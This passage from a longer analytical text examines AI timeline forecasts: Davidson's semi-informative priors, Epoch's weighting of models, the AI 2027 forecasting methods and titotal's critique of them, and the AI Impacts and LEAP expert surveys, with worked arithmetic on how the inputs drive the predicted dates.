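Cotra used the absence of transformative AI in 2020 to rule out the lowest compute requirements. Her colleague Tom Davidson based a forecast on that kind of evidence in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field, and who learns each year how much effort researchers have put in and that they have not yet built AGI. Davidson estimated that this person should give AGI about an 8% chance of arriving by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. By AGI he meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

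### A forecast from past failures

Davidson started from Laplace's *rule of succession*, which treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. If every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely before the first trial, the probability of success on the next trial after n failures is 1/(n + 2). After the 64 years of failure up to 2020, the probability of success is 1/66 for the next year and about 20% by 2036.

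Davidson thought this was much too high, because the rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten. The rule's estimate also depends on how long a trial is. With one-month trials, the chance of success in the first ten years rises to 99%.

His more general rule replaces the initial 50% with a *first-trial probability* of 1/N. A further number, v, which he called the number of virtual successes, sets how firmly the forecaster holds that initial view. After n failures, the probability that the next trial succeeds is

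1/(N + n/v).

Suppose a forecaster starts with a probability of 1/100 and then sees 100 failures. The probability falls to 1/200 if v = 1, only to 1/110 if v = 10, and to 1/1,100 if v = 0.1. Davidson found the last two updates unreasonable and preferred values of v between 0.5 and 1.

When v is 1, multiplying the yearly chances of failure together gives a simple formula for the probability of success within the next m trials:

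m/(N + n + m − 1).

With Davidson's central first-trial probability of 1/300 and 64 failed yearly trials, the probability of AGI in the remaining 16 years is 16/379, or 4.2%. Without the failures it would be 16/315, or 5.1%, so they lowered the forecast by less than one percentage point. Under Laplace's rule, the same failures lower it from 94% to 20%. A long run of failures lowers a forecast sharply only if early success seemed likely at the start. People who give AGI a very low probability because the field has been trying for so long are therefore relying mostly on how hard they initially thought the problem was.

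### Reference classes and start dates

The first-trial probability matters most, and Davidson estimated it by comparing AGI with four groups of other achievements.

| Reference class | First-trial probability it suggests | How informative Davidson found it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; perhaps 1/300 or 1/50 | Most |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
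| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

He did not find it useful to combine these with a formula. He settled on a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100 after considering how relevant each class was, so his weights are implicit. He thought mathematical conjectures, the class with the best data, were the least like AGI. For ambitious technologies, he had eleven examples with a median completion time of 75 years, but he had chosen them from fields that succeeded, and he used 1/300 partly to correct for that. The figure for transformative technologies assumes that history contains two comparable events.

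Over Davidson's preferred range, the probability of AGI by 2036 runs from 1.5% to 8.9%. He thought a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

The start date matters less. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, counting failures from 2000, when roughly brain-level computing first became affordable, instead of from 1956 raises the forecast from 4.2% to 4.8%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have always tried to automate their work, lowers it to 0.22%, but that calculation gives ancient years the same weight as modern ones. When Davidson weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the period before 1956 counted as only 140 to 220 trials and the forecast was about 3%.

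### What counts as a trial

A calendar year is a crude measure of effort, so Davidson also defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far. He reasoned that this change should not affect the forecast if AI research had grown at the usual rate for a research field. He set the usual rate at 4.3% a year, based on the growth of American research since 1930, and AI's rate at about 11%, based on the growth in published papers. AI's faster growth means more trials each year, which raises the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%.

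Davidson's third definition counted a new trial each time the compute used in the largest AI development effort to date grew by 1%. To set the first-trial probability, he needed to know how many doublings of compute are worth one doubling of research effort. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, by a factor of 44 in seven years. That is about five and a half doublings in a period when total research effort roughly doubled, and Davidson used a value of five.

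| Compute doublings worth one doubling of research | By 2036, if the largest run costs $100 million | By 2036, if it costs $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 22% |
| 5 | 7% | 13% |
| 10 | 4% | 8% |

Both the exchange rate and the budget are judgements, and together they change the forecast about fivefold. Davidson then added other ways of setting the first-trial probability, including a lifetime anchor and an evolution anchor. These gave higher results, partly because some of them started counting failures from a very recent date. Davidson weighted four such approaches equally and got a central estimate of 15% for compute-based trials.

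The part of Davidson's method that gives the highest probabilities shares several inputs with Cotra's, including the evolution estimate and the projections of computing prices, which he took from her draft. His method is usually described as an alternative to hers, which is accurate for the part based on calendar years.

### Weights that change with the evidence

Davidson treated the competing versions of his rule as hypotheses, gave each a weight, and used Bayes' theorem to update the weights to reflect that AGI had not been built by 2020. For example, a forecaster might start with equal weights on first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000. With v = 1 and a first-trial probability of 1/N, the chance of 64 straight failures is (N − 1)/(N + 63), which is 12%, 61% and 94% for the three. Dividing each of these by their sum gives updated weights of about 7%, 36% and 56%. The probability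 of AGI by 2036 falls from 9.5% with the original weights to 5.4% with the updated ones.

The same calculation applies to the possibility that AGI can't be built at all. If this possibility has a weight of 20% in 1956 and the rest goes to a first-trial probability of 1/300, its weight rises only to 23% by 2020. With a first-trial probability of 1/10, the weight would rise much more, and Davidson took this as a reason to distrust first-trial probabilities that high.

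For his final estimate, he gave initial weights of 30% each to calendar years, researcher-years and compute, and 10% to AGI being impossible. He gave a start date of 1956 a weight of 85% and a start date of 2000 a weight of 15%. The result was an 8% probability of AGI by 2036. Cautious inputs gave 1% and aggressive inputs gave 18%, and he said he had chosen the weights by intuition. *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives his estimates for other years as about 6% by 2030 and 11% by 2050.

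The updating is more disciplined than in the biological anchors forecast, where Cotra adjusted two weights by hand, but it uses only one fact, that AGI has not arrived. With the same spending and number of researchers, Davidson's rule would give the same forecast whether AI systems had improved enormously since 2020 or hardly at all. He acknowledged this and thought it made his near-term probabilities too high, because the systems of 2021 were plainly far from AGI. He calculated that five more years without AGI, to the end of 2025, would lower the central estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. Those years have now passed, and few people who followed AI during them would say that AGI by 2036 had become less likely. The 4.6% is best read as a starting point that ignores most of what has been learned about AI.

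### Eight people weight the same five models

In 2023, Epoch AI asked eight of its staff to weight five models of when transformative AI or AGI would arrive. Two were Cotra's and Davidson's. A third estimated what share of the necessary insights researchers had already found, then assumed that new ones would keep arriving at the historical rate. The whole brain emulation model estimated when people could scan a brain and simulate it in detail. The last, on phase transitions, predicted the next jump in the economy's growth rate from the number of times the economy had doubled between past jumps.

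The staff were asked to weight each model by how likely its assumptions and method were to be essentially accurate. Their answers varied widely, as two of the eight show.

| Model | Probability by 2050 | Average weight | Respondent 3 | Respondent 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 47% | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.14 |
| Semi-informative priors | 11% | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| Phase transitions | 8% | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
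| Insights | 8% | 0.03 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Whole brain emulation | 25% | 0.03 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Weighted average | | 29% | 41% | 16% |

The same five models give about a 41% chance by 2050 with respondent 3's weights and about 16% with respondent 5's. By 2100 the figures are 69% and 33%, so respondent 3's median is before 2100 and respondent 5's is after. The choice of weights makes little difference for 2030 (7% and 5%), because none of the models gives more than an 8% chance by then.

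These averages come from multiplying the weights by the probabilities in Epoch's tables, whereas Epoch first fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each model's known probabilities and then pooled the curves. The results differ slightly. For the average weights, Epoch reported 27% by 2050, and the hand calculation gives 29%.

Epoch's combined median for the five models was 2089, with a 10% date of 2032 and a 90% date of 3022. The 90% date is so late because of models that assign a large probability to arrival many centuries from now, or never.

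### Epoch's two pooling rules

The same eight people also weighted five forecasts based on judgement: AI Impacts' 2022 survey, Metaculus, Samotsvety, Cotra's personal forecast and Karnofsky's. For these, they rated how likely each forecaster or group was to be well calibrated. Samotsvety got the largest average weight, 0.40, and the survey the smallest, 0.08. The combined median was 2045.

Epoch combined the models with a linear pool and the judgements with the geometric mean of odds. Each model starts from different assumptions, so Epoch treated its weight as the probability that those assumptions hold. The judgements were all-things-considered forecasts by people with different information, and Epoch combined them by what it regarded as best practice among forecasters. The models and judgements correspond to the rival hypotheses and informed people distinguished earlier, and Epoch was unusually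 clear about what each set of weights meant.

The models don't fit the first description very well, though. Davidson's assumptions and Cotra's can both be reasonable, because his are meant for someone who has not yet looked at how AI works. Epoch described the models as suited to forming a prior and the judgements as closer to a final view. If Cotra's model contains good evidence about compute, forecasters should update Davidson's prior on that evidence. Averaging the two treats the prior's lack of information as a reason to expect a late date. The emulation model estimates when a technology will arrive that might produce transformative AI but isn't necessary for it, so at most it gives a latest date for one route.

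The 44-year gap between the two medians comes mainly from the inputs, not the pooling formulas. Pooling the models with the geometric mean of odds gives a probability of about 24% by 2050, against 29% with the linear pool. For the judgements, both formulas give 57%. Epoch warned that its aggregates were even more sensitive to the pooling method than to the weights, which may be true of the far tails but isn't true of the 2050 probabilities.

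The weights also mattered much less for the judgements. Each respondent's weights give a probability by 2050 of between 54% and 59%, because the five forecasts were similar. They were similar partly because they overlapped. Cotra's personal forecast was an update of her own model, and Karnofsky had drawn on several of the models in the review, including hers. Epoch staff who had given more weight to her model also tended to give more to her personal forecast. A narrow range of results under different weights is therefore only weak evidence that the results are right.

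Epoch's curve-fitting also added some judgement. Epoch fitted a curve through Karnofsky's probabilities for 2060 and 2100 and left out his figure for 2036, which was only a minimum. The curve gives 24% by 2030, a number Karnofsky never stated, and it went into the pool with a weight of 0.12. Epoch warned that this extrapolation would probably miss important parts of his view.

It is unclear why the judgements gave so much earlier dates than the models. Epoch suggested that people were using information from recent progress that none of the models included, but these people may also have accepted Cotra's approach and preferred inputs that implied faster progress.

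### The two methods behind AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. Its timelines were shorter than any in Epoch's review and had a narrower target. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* estimates when the leading company will have a *superhuman coder*, an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. The forecast uses this milestone, which comes before AGI, because such a system would probably speed up AI research.

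Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, the main forecasters, used two methods. *Time-horizon extension* extrapolates METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, defined as the time the tasks take a person. *Benchmarks and gaps*, the method they preferred, estimates when AI systems will reach the top score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and then adds the time needed to get from there to a superhuman coder. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders* reports that all the forecasts gave a substantial chance of superhuman coders arriving in 2027, although none of the scenario's authors had 2027 as their median year.

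In the time-horizon method, a forecaster judges how long a task an AI system must be able to complete to count as a superhuman coder. Lifland chose ten years and Jurkovic a month and a half, both at an 80% success rate. The horizon in early 2025 was about 15 minutes, and their central estimate of its doubling time was four and a half months. They gave roughly a 40% probability to this doubling time staying constant, and about the same to *superexponential* growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The model then shortened the predicted time to account for AI speeding up its own development.

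With constant doubling, the wait is the number of doublings times 4.5 months. If each doubling is 10% shorter, the wait for n doublings is

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/0.1 = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

Counting a working year as 2,000 hours and leaving out the speedup from AI research, the central values give these waits:

| Required horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 45 months | 29 months |
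| 10 years (Lifland) | 73 months | 37 months |

The two forecasters' required horizons differ by a factor of 80. This puts their dates more than two years apart if the doubling time is constant, but only about eight months apart on the superexponential curve. The choice of curve therefore also determines how much the other main judgement, the required horizon, affects the forecast date.

### titotal's critique

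A computational physicist who writes as titotal criticized this curve in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025. Under its formula, the wait can never exceed 45 months, because the curve reaches an infinite time horizon at that point, whatever the starting horizon or the task length the forecaster requires. In an experiment titotal described, a Reddit user changed the starting horizon in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

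Getting from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 36 doublings. At a constant rate, they would delay Jurkovic's coder by more than 13 years, but on the superexponential curve they delay it by only 15 months. The forecast date therefore depends mostly on the shape of the curve, since an error of a factor of sixty billion in the main measurement barely changes it.

titotal also objected that the 10% figure had no stated uncertainty, although it was among the most influential numbers in the model, and that the reasons for it were weak. Lifland and Jurkovic had argued that the step from week-long to year-long tasks might be about half as hard as the step from hour-long to week-long ones. Each step is roughly six doublings, and 0.9⁶ is 0.53, so the arithmetic is right. But titotal doubted the premise, since AI systems learn from examples and there are far more examples of short tasks than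 of long ones. METR had measured faster growth in 2024 and 2025 than over the whole period since 2019, but from few data points, and a single jump to a faster steady rate would look the same.

They had also argued that shorter delays between training and release supported acceleration. But if these delays have shrunk, growth measured by release dates looks faster than it was, which weakens the case for acceleration. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

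Lifland had also checked the critique for factual errors before publication, and he accepted some of its other points while disagreeing on method. He defended giving superexponential growth a probability of 45%. One argument for it is hard to dismiss, since an AI system that can do everything people can do has no finite time horizon, so the curve must turn upward eventually. That argument doesn't show that the upturn has begun or that 10% is the right rate. Lifland also argued that the least bad model available is worth publishing even if it is flawed, because readers can then see the reasoning and improve on it. titotal's critique is fairly good evidence for this, since nobody could have found the problem if only a date had been published. A revised version of the model replaced the fixed 10% with a range of values and lengthened Lifland's timelines noticeably but not greatly.

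### The December 2025 model

The AI Futures Project replaced both methods with a new model in December 2025. It forecasts an *automated coder*, a slightly weaker milestone than the superhuman coder. This milestone is reached when the leading AI company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model estimates how much effective compute this takes and projects how fast effective compute will grow, including the feedback loop in which AI systems contribute to AI research. In this first version, the forecaster still had to choose the time horizon that an automated coder would need, and the model converted that choice into effective compute.

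In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Part of the change came from a different judgement about the required time horizon. If AI systems' time horizon doubles every four and a half months, halving the requirement brings the date forward by four and a half months, and cutting it to a third brings it forward by about seven. A shift of a year and a half would require a sixteenfold cut, unless faster growth or stronger feedback accounted for part of it. Changes in the required horizon are still worth separating from other changes, because they can move a date by months without any new measurement of AI systems.

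### Three anchors for the automated coder

By August 2026 the forecasters saw their reliance on time horizons as a serious weakness. They did not know which horizon corresponded to an automated coder, or whether any finite one did, and people disagreed strongly about whether growth was superexponential. They kept the time-horizon anchor and added coding uplift and revenue as anchors.

*Coding uplift* is the factor by which AI speeds up the work of software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the forecasters assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. A simplified version of the method uses three numbers, which Kokotajlo's central estimates put at a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That would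 put the automated coder in spring 2028, counting from August 2026.

Evidence on the present uplift is poor. A METR study found values between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought were too low because engineers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4 in an internal survey in April 2026. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, privately estimated 1.7 for AI research work as a whole. Keeping the target at 20, these choices give very different waits:

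| Present uplift | Doubling time | Wait for an uplift of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 5 months | 44 months |
| 2 | 5 months | 21 months |
| 4 | 5 months | 13 months |
| 4 | 3.5 months | 9 months |

The forecasters also had to use judgement to set the doubling time. Anthropic's surveys showed uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 had grown twelvefold, a doubling time of about two months. The forecasters lengthened this to three and a half months because the latest model, Claude Mythos Preview, was above the long-term trend. If staff always exaggerate by the same proportion, the estimated growth rate is still correct but the estimate of the present level is too high. Kokotajlo used five months partly because he trusted Lifland's and Greenblatt's sense that growth was slower, so even the method that looks most like trend extrapolation relies partly on expert opinion.

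For the revenue anchor, the forecasters assumed that the leading company's annual revenue grows exponentially with AI capability. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The forecaster guesses a company's annual revenue when it reaches the automated coder milestone, and the model converts that revenue into a capability level. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters expected a slowdown and used a current rate of five- to sevenfold a year. Revenue also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company reserves for customers, so they had to allow for both by judgement.

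The model runs separately with each of three anchors (uplift, time horizon and revenue), then combines the resulting distributions in a weighted mixture, or linear pool. Each author chooses the weights. They gave uplift the most weight because its value for an automated coder is easier to estimate and its growth seems closer to exponential. Time horizon is easier to measure, and revenue is the least direct evidence about coding.

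Kokotajlo was struck that the three anchors gave him nearly the same date, and this made him somewhat more confident. He had picked the parameters without first calculating the dates. The agreement is weaker support than it seems because the anchors only set the capability at which coding becomes automated. All three share the same projected compute growth and feedback from AI research, so an error in either would move every date in the same direction. Kokotajlo also chose the inputs for all three. The forecasters acknowledged that they might have leaned unconsciously toward their existing views, and disclosed that Lifland had looked at results from the simplified uplift model before setting his own uplift parameters.

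### From the model to the authors' own forecasts

Each author then adjusts the model's output by judgement. AI 2027 made only a brief allowance for geopolitics and the economy at this step, with no further explanation. The August 2026 adjustments are easier to follow.

Kokotajlo kept the model's date for the automated coder almost unchanged. He narrowed the distribution slightly because the anchors agreed, and moved it one month earlier to account for how closely events had followed the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland moved his date later to allow for model errors and possible training data shortages. He had done the same in 2025, when the earlier model's median for a superhuman coder was December 2028 and his own was 2030. He thought the later date now looked better. His correction was smaller this time because the new model had been tested more thoroughly.

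Brendan Halstead, the third author, thought the model was too confident. It gave him a 70% chance that an automated coder would arrive by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, which he reduced to 60% and 80%. He would have got roughly the same result by giving an eighth of the weight to arrival after 2035, much as Cotra reserved 10% for the possibility that none of her anchors was high enough.

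For the later period, in which AI goes on to surpass top experts at virtually all cognitive work, he altered the simulations themselves. In some simulations he capped the length of this period at two, five or ten years, to allow for the automation of hardware research, which the model leaves out. In a quarter of them he set a minimum of six months, in case the model had missed a bottleneck. These are clearly judgements, since the numbers are round, but he wrote them down, so a reader can replace any of them and see the effect.

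The group also changed what its dates mean. All three authors now forecast what would happen if AI developed as fast as is technically feasible, whereas previously some had allowed for government intervention and others had not. A deliberate slowdown would therefore not be evidence against these forecasts, and someone who wants to know when an automated coder will arrive also has to judge whether a slowdown will happen.

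Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians have stayed about two years apart throughout. Both are now closer to the present, so on the April figures Lifland's is nearly twice as far away as Kokotajlo's, up from about one and a half times. When a reader raised this, Lifland replied that the ratio overstates the practical difference, since one day and ten days would call for much the same action, but he agreed that the lack of convergence was somewhat concerning. They use the same model and have access to the same data, so their disagreement must come from the parameters they choose and the corrections they make afterwards.

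## Surveys of experts on AI timelines

A survey of thousands of people depends much less on any one person's judgement than Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts do. AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers about timelines in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with almost the same questions each time.

### How AI Impacts turns answers into a curve

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes a 2023 survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues of people who had published the year before at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. The team collected about 21,800 names and found 18,459 working email addresses. They offered everyone $50 because a pilot had shown that more people took part when offered that amount, and 2,778 people (15%) responded. For the 2022 survey, they had contacted a random half of the people who had published at two of the conferences, and 738 (17%) responded.

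Respondents answered in one of two formats, assigned at random. In the fixed-probabilities format, they gave the number of years until HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. In the fixed-years format, they gave the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. Each format produces three points on a respondent's cumulative probability curve.

Grace and colleagues then fitted a two-parameter gamma distribution to each person's three points and averaged the curves at every date, using 1,714 curves for HLMI. This is a linear pool with equal weights, so a survey has weights too, although nobody chooses them individually. Someone who has hardly thought about timelines gets the same weight as someone who has studied them for years, and the 85% who did not respond get no weight.

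A gamma distribution has only two adjustable parameters, so it can't always fit the three points from a respondent's forecast. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) replaced the gamma distributions with curves that match all three points, and the average hardly changed.

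The pooling rule made more difference. Adamczewski couldn't use the geometric mean of odds, because at almost every date many of the individual curves are practically at 0 or 1. Averaging people's dates fails too. For the automation of all occupations, the average date given for a 50% chance was 784,000 years away, because Grace and colleagues had recorded "never" as 100 million years. Three such answers from the roughly 390 people asked in that format would be enough to produce this average.

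The median of the individual curves gives lower probabilities than the linear pool at early dates and higher ones later. The early difference comes from a minority who expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) soon. In the fixed-years format, the mean probability of HLMI within ten years was 18% and the median was 10%. Adamczewski chose the median partly for convenience and had very low confidence that it was an improvement.

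### The same question in two formats

Experts give different timelines when asked for a date than when asked for a probability, though the two questions should produce the same curve. In 2023, answers in the fixed-probabilities format, which asks for dates, gave even odds of HLMI by 2040, 17 years away. Answers in the fixed-years format, which asks for probabilities, gave even odds by 2057, 34 years away. The published median of 2047 lies between the two. Grace and colleagues found that the fixed-years format also gave later dates in 2016 and 2022, so the difference is not limited to one sample.

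Anchoring could produce this gap. Someone asked for the year by which the probability reaches 50% might start from the present and move forward too little, which gives an early date. Someone asked for the probability within 20 years might start from zero and move up too little, which implies a late date. This explanation is a guess, but it matches the direction of the gap. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment with air distances and similar quantities, two equivalent questions also produced different probability curves.

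### Tasks and occupations

The wording of the target has an even larger effect. In the 2023 survey, randomly chosen groups from the same sample gave median dates of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The second question received 774 usable answers.

The order of these dates is more puzzling than the gap between them. If an occupation is just a set of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so full automation should become feasible no later than HLMI, but the researchers put it 69 years later. The gap was 75 years in the 2016 survey and 104 years in the 2022 survey.

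Some respondents may believe that an occupation involves more than its separate tasks, such as deciding which of them to do. But the questions also differed in other ways. Respondents asked about full automation first had to estimate when truck drivers, shop assistants, surgeons and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last automated. That probably made them think of the hardest cases, while respondents asked about "every task" did not have to name a difficult one. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap. AI Impacts could test the effect of the preliminary questions by leaving them out for a random half of respondents.

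The later median is also less stable. Adamczewski found that opinion about full automation by 2080 or 2100 split into two camps, one with probabilities near zero and the other near 100%. As with the invented forecasters A and B, the pooled curve rises slowly between the camps. In his reconstruction of the published method, it reaches 20% in 2051, 50% in 2110 and 80% only in 2843. It gains about half a percentage point a year between 2051 and 2110, so a five-point change in the pooled probability would move the median by about ten years.

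Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. One reported the medians for both HLMI and full automation, six reported only the HLMI median, and 13 reported neither. He recommended a combined estimate that weights the two questions equally, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. This makes it harder to quote only the convenient date, but the equal weighting is also subjective, and it makes the estimate worse if one question measures people's beliefs better than the other.

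The 2047 median is therefore best read as the answer to one particular question. The confidence band around Grace and colleagues' curve shows only how precisely they know the average answer to that question. Individual researchers' answers vary far more. In Adamczewski's combined analysis, the middle half ranged from a 1% to a 60% chance by 2048.

### Changes from survey to survey

Comparing surveys avoids part of the problem, since a bias that is the same in every survey cancels out. AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press article, AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median was 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for full automation.

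The 2022 medians were 2060 for HLMI and 2164 for full automation. Over two and a half years, the median wait roughly halved for both, from 38 years to 18 for HLMI and from 142 years to 74 for full automation. The two questions produced very different dates but similar proportional shifts, so the shift towards earlier dates is better supported than either date.

Between 2016 and 2022, the median forecast for HLMI moved one year earlier, while the median for full automation moved 28 years later. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, near-term expectations changed much less than long-term ones. Grace and colleagues asked about 32 specific tasks in both years, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. The median dates for these tasks moved one year earlier on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later, while HLMI moved 13 years earlier. Most of the tasks were expected within about ten years, so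 their dates had less room to move, but it is still odd for researchers who expected most milestones only slightly sooner to expect HLMI 13 years sooner. Some of the change may reflect a new general impression of the field after ChatGPT rather than a revised estimate of the remaining steps.

A change in the sample is a less likely explanation for that drop. The 2023 survey covered four more venues than the 2022 survey, but respondents from the original two conferences gave much the same answers as the rest.

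Sarma and colleagues mention another possible bias, the moving horizon, in which forecasters always place AGI about 15 to 25 years away. The evidence is a small set of historical predictions. The HLMI medians of 2023 and 2024 fit this pattern, at 24 and 18 years away, but those of 2016 and 2022 were 45 and 38 years away. The median wait fell by 27 years between 2016 and 2024, so the surveyed researchers were not simply repeating a fixed distance.

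### The LEAP panel

AI Impacts draws a new sample for each survey, while the Forecasting Research Institute, which earlier ran a forecasting contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, surveys the same people every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes this panel, known as LEAP, as covering computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public. The panel also includes people from industry and policy research, and a group of superforecasters.

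Surveying the same people again shows whether individuals have changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the forecasts of 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026. They rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an example of level 8 and agriculture of level 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of the participants stayed within one point of their earlier forecast.

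The spring survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, also asked about AGI. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Nobody can measure this directly, so the institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI existed. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave 80%.

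The institute then asked when this would happen if it happened before 2100. The experts' median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. These dates leave out the 20% chance that the panel will not agree this century, so they come earlier than ordinary medians. Multiplying by 80% gives the experts' probability without the condition:

| Year | Chance if AGI is agreed to exist before 2100 | Chance overall |
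|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, around 2057. This date is approximate because it combines the medians of two separate sets of answers. Still, 2050 is about seven years too early to quote as the date by which experts give AGI a 50% chance.

LEAP's definition is easier to satisfy than HLMI in most respects. It leaves out physical work, allows failure on a tenth of the tasks and lets the machine cost more than a person. Yet LEAP's overall median is about 15 years later than the 2042 median from AI Impacts, whose survey was taken more than a year earlier. Some of LEAP's conditions do favour a later date, since the system must beat very good professionals, be on sale and have been recognised by the panel. The surveys also polled different groups of experts and combined their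 answers differently. Because of all these differences, the gap can't show which group is more sceptical.

### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

In its first survey, the institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked experts which would fit best. It reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance.

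Critics objected first to the choice of scenarios. Even in the slow one, AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots could make coffee and load some dishwashers. There was no option for less progress. A coauthor of the report replied that panelists only had to choose the best match, so the slow scenario also covered anything slower. That rule is reasonable, but calling the scenario "slow" may still have influenced what panelists thought was normal. Partition dependence would also pull their answers towards a third for each scenario.

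The second objection was that the institute had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, not how probable each scenario was. Suppose one expert sees a 25% chance that progress will be so obviously rapid that 95% of the panel will choose that scenario, and a 75% chance that 5% will. The average share this expert expects is 27.5%. Another expert is certain that progress will be mixed and that 27.5% of the panel will call it rapid. Both give the same answer, but only the first thinks that most of the panel might choose the rapid scenario. If the first expert reported the most likely share instead of the average, the answer would be 5%.

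The author at first defended presenting the shares as probabilities, partly because accurate answers can be rewarded by scoring them against the panel's later votes. After further criticism, including from titotal, the institute changed its wording. The report now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario, according to a note on the launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. The new wording describes the result correctly, but the probabilities remain unknown because nobody collected them. The 2026 AGI question avoids this problem because it asks for the chance that a majority will agree.

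### Survey dates beside the other forecasts

The table below compares the surveys with compute-based forecasts and forecasts from the Metaculus platform. Grace and colleagues report the Metaculus medians for 2023 and 2025, and Sarma and colleagues report the 2026 median.

| When made | Forecast | What it was about | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Cotra's model | Compute to train transformative AI becomes affordable | 2052 |
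| Summer 2022 | AI Impacts survey | HLMI: every task | 2060 |
| Summer 2022 | AI Impacts survey | Every occupation | 2164 |
| August 2022 | Cotra's own forecast | Transformative AI | 2040 |
| 2023 | Metaculus | AGI, by the platform's criteria | 2039 |
| October 2023 | AI Impacts survey | HLMI: every task | 2047 |
| October 2023 | AI Impacts survey | Every occupation | 2116 |
| December 2024 | AI Impacts survey | HLMI: every task | 2042 |
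| December 2024 | AI Impacts survey | Every occupation | 2098 |
| January 2025 | Metaculus | AGI, by the platform's criteria | 2031 |
| Early 2026 | Metaculus | AGI, by the platform's criteria | About 2033 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo and Lifland | Automated coder | Mid-2028 and mid-2030 |
| April–May 2026 | LEAP experts | Panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050 if before 2100; about 2057 overall |

The surveys' forecast dates for HLMI were 20 years later than Cotra's in 2022, 8 years later than Metaculus's in 2023 and 11 years later than Metaculus's around the start of 2025. Different definitions should explain some of these gaps, since HLMI includes all physical work and Metaculus sets a lower bar for AGI.

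It is unclear how much of the gap the difference in definitions explains. Changing the wording of the target moved AI Impacts' own medians by 56 to 104 years, so definitions could in principle account for all of it. But in 2023 the two answer formats gave results 17 years apart for the same definition. The gaps of 8 and 11 years are smaller than that, so they could disappear or grow if both groups answered the same question in the same format.

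In 2026, the LEAP and Metaculus forecasts differ by about 24 years, and some of that gap is probably real disagreement. Both targets are called AGI and neither requires machines to do all physical work, although LEAP's definition is more demanding. Comparing LEAP with the automated coder is less informative, since the same forecaster could expect an automated coder in 2030 and LEAP's AGI decades later.

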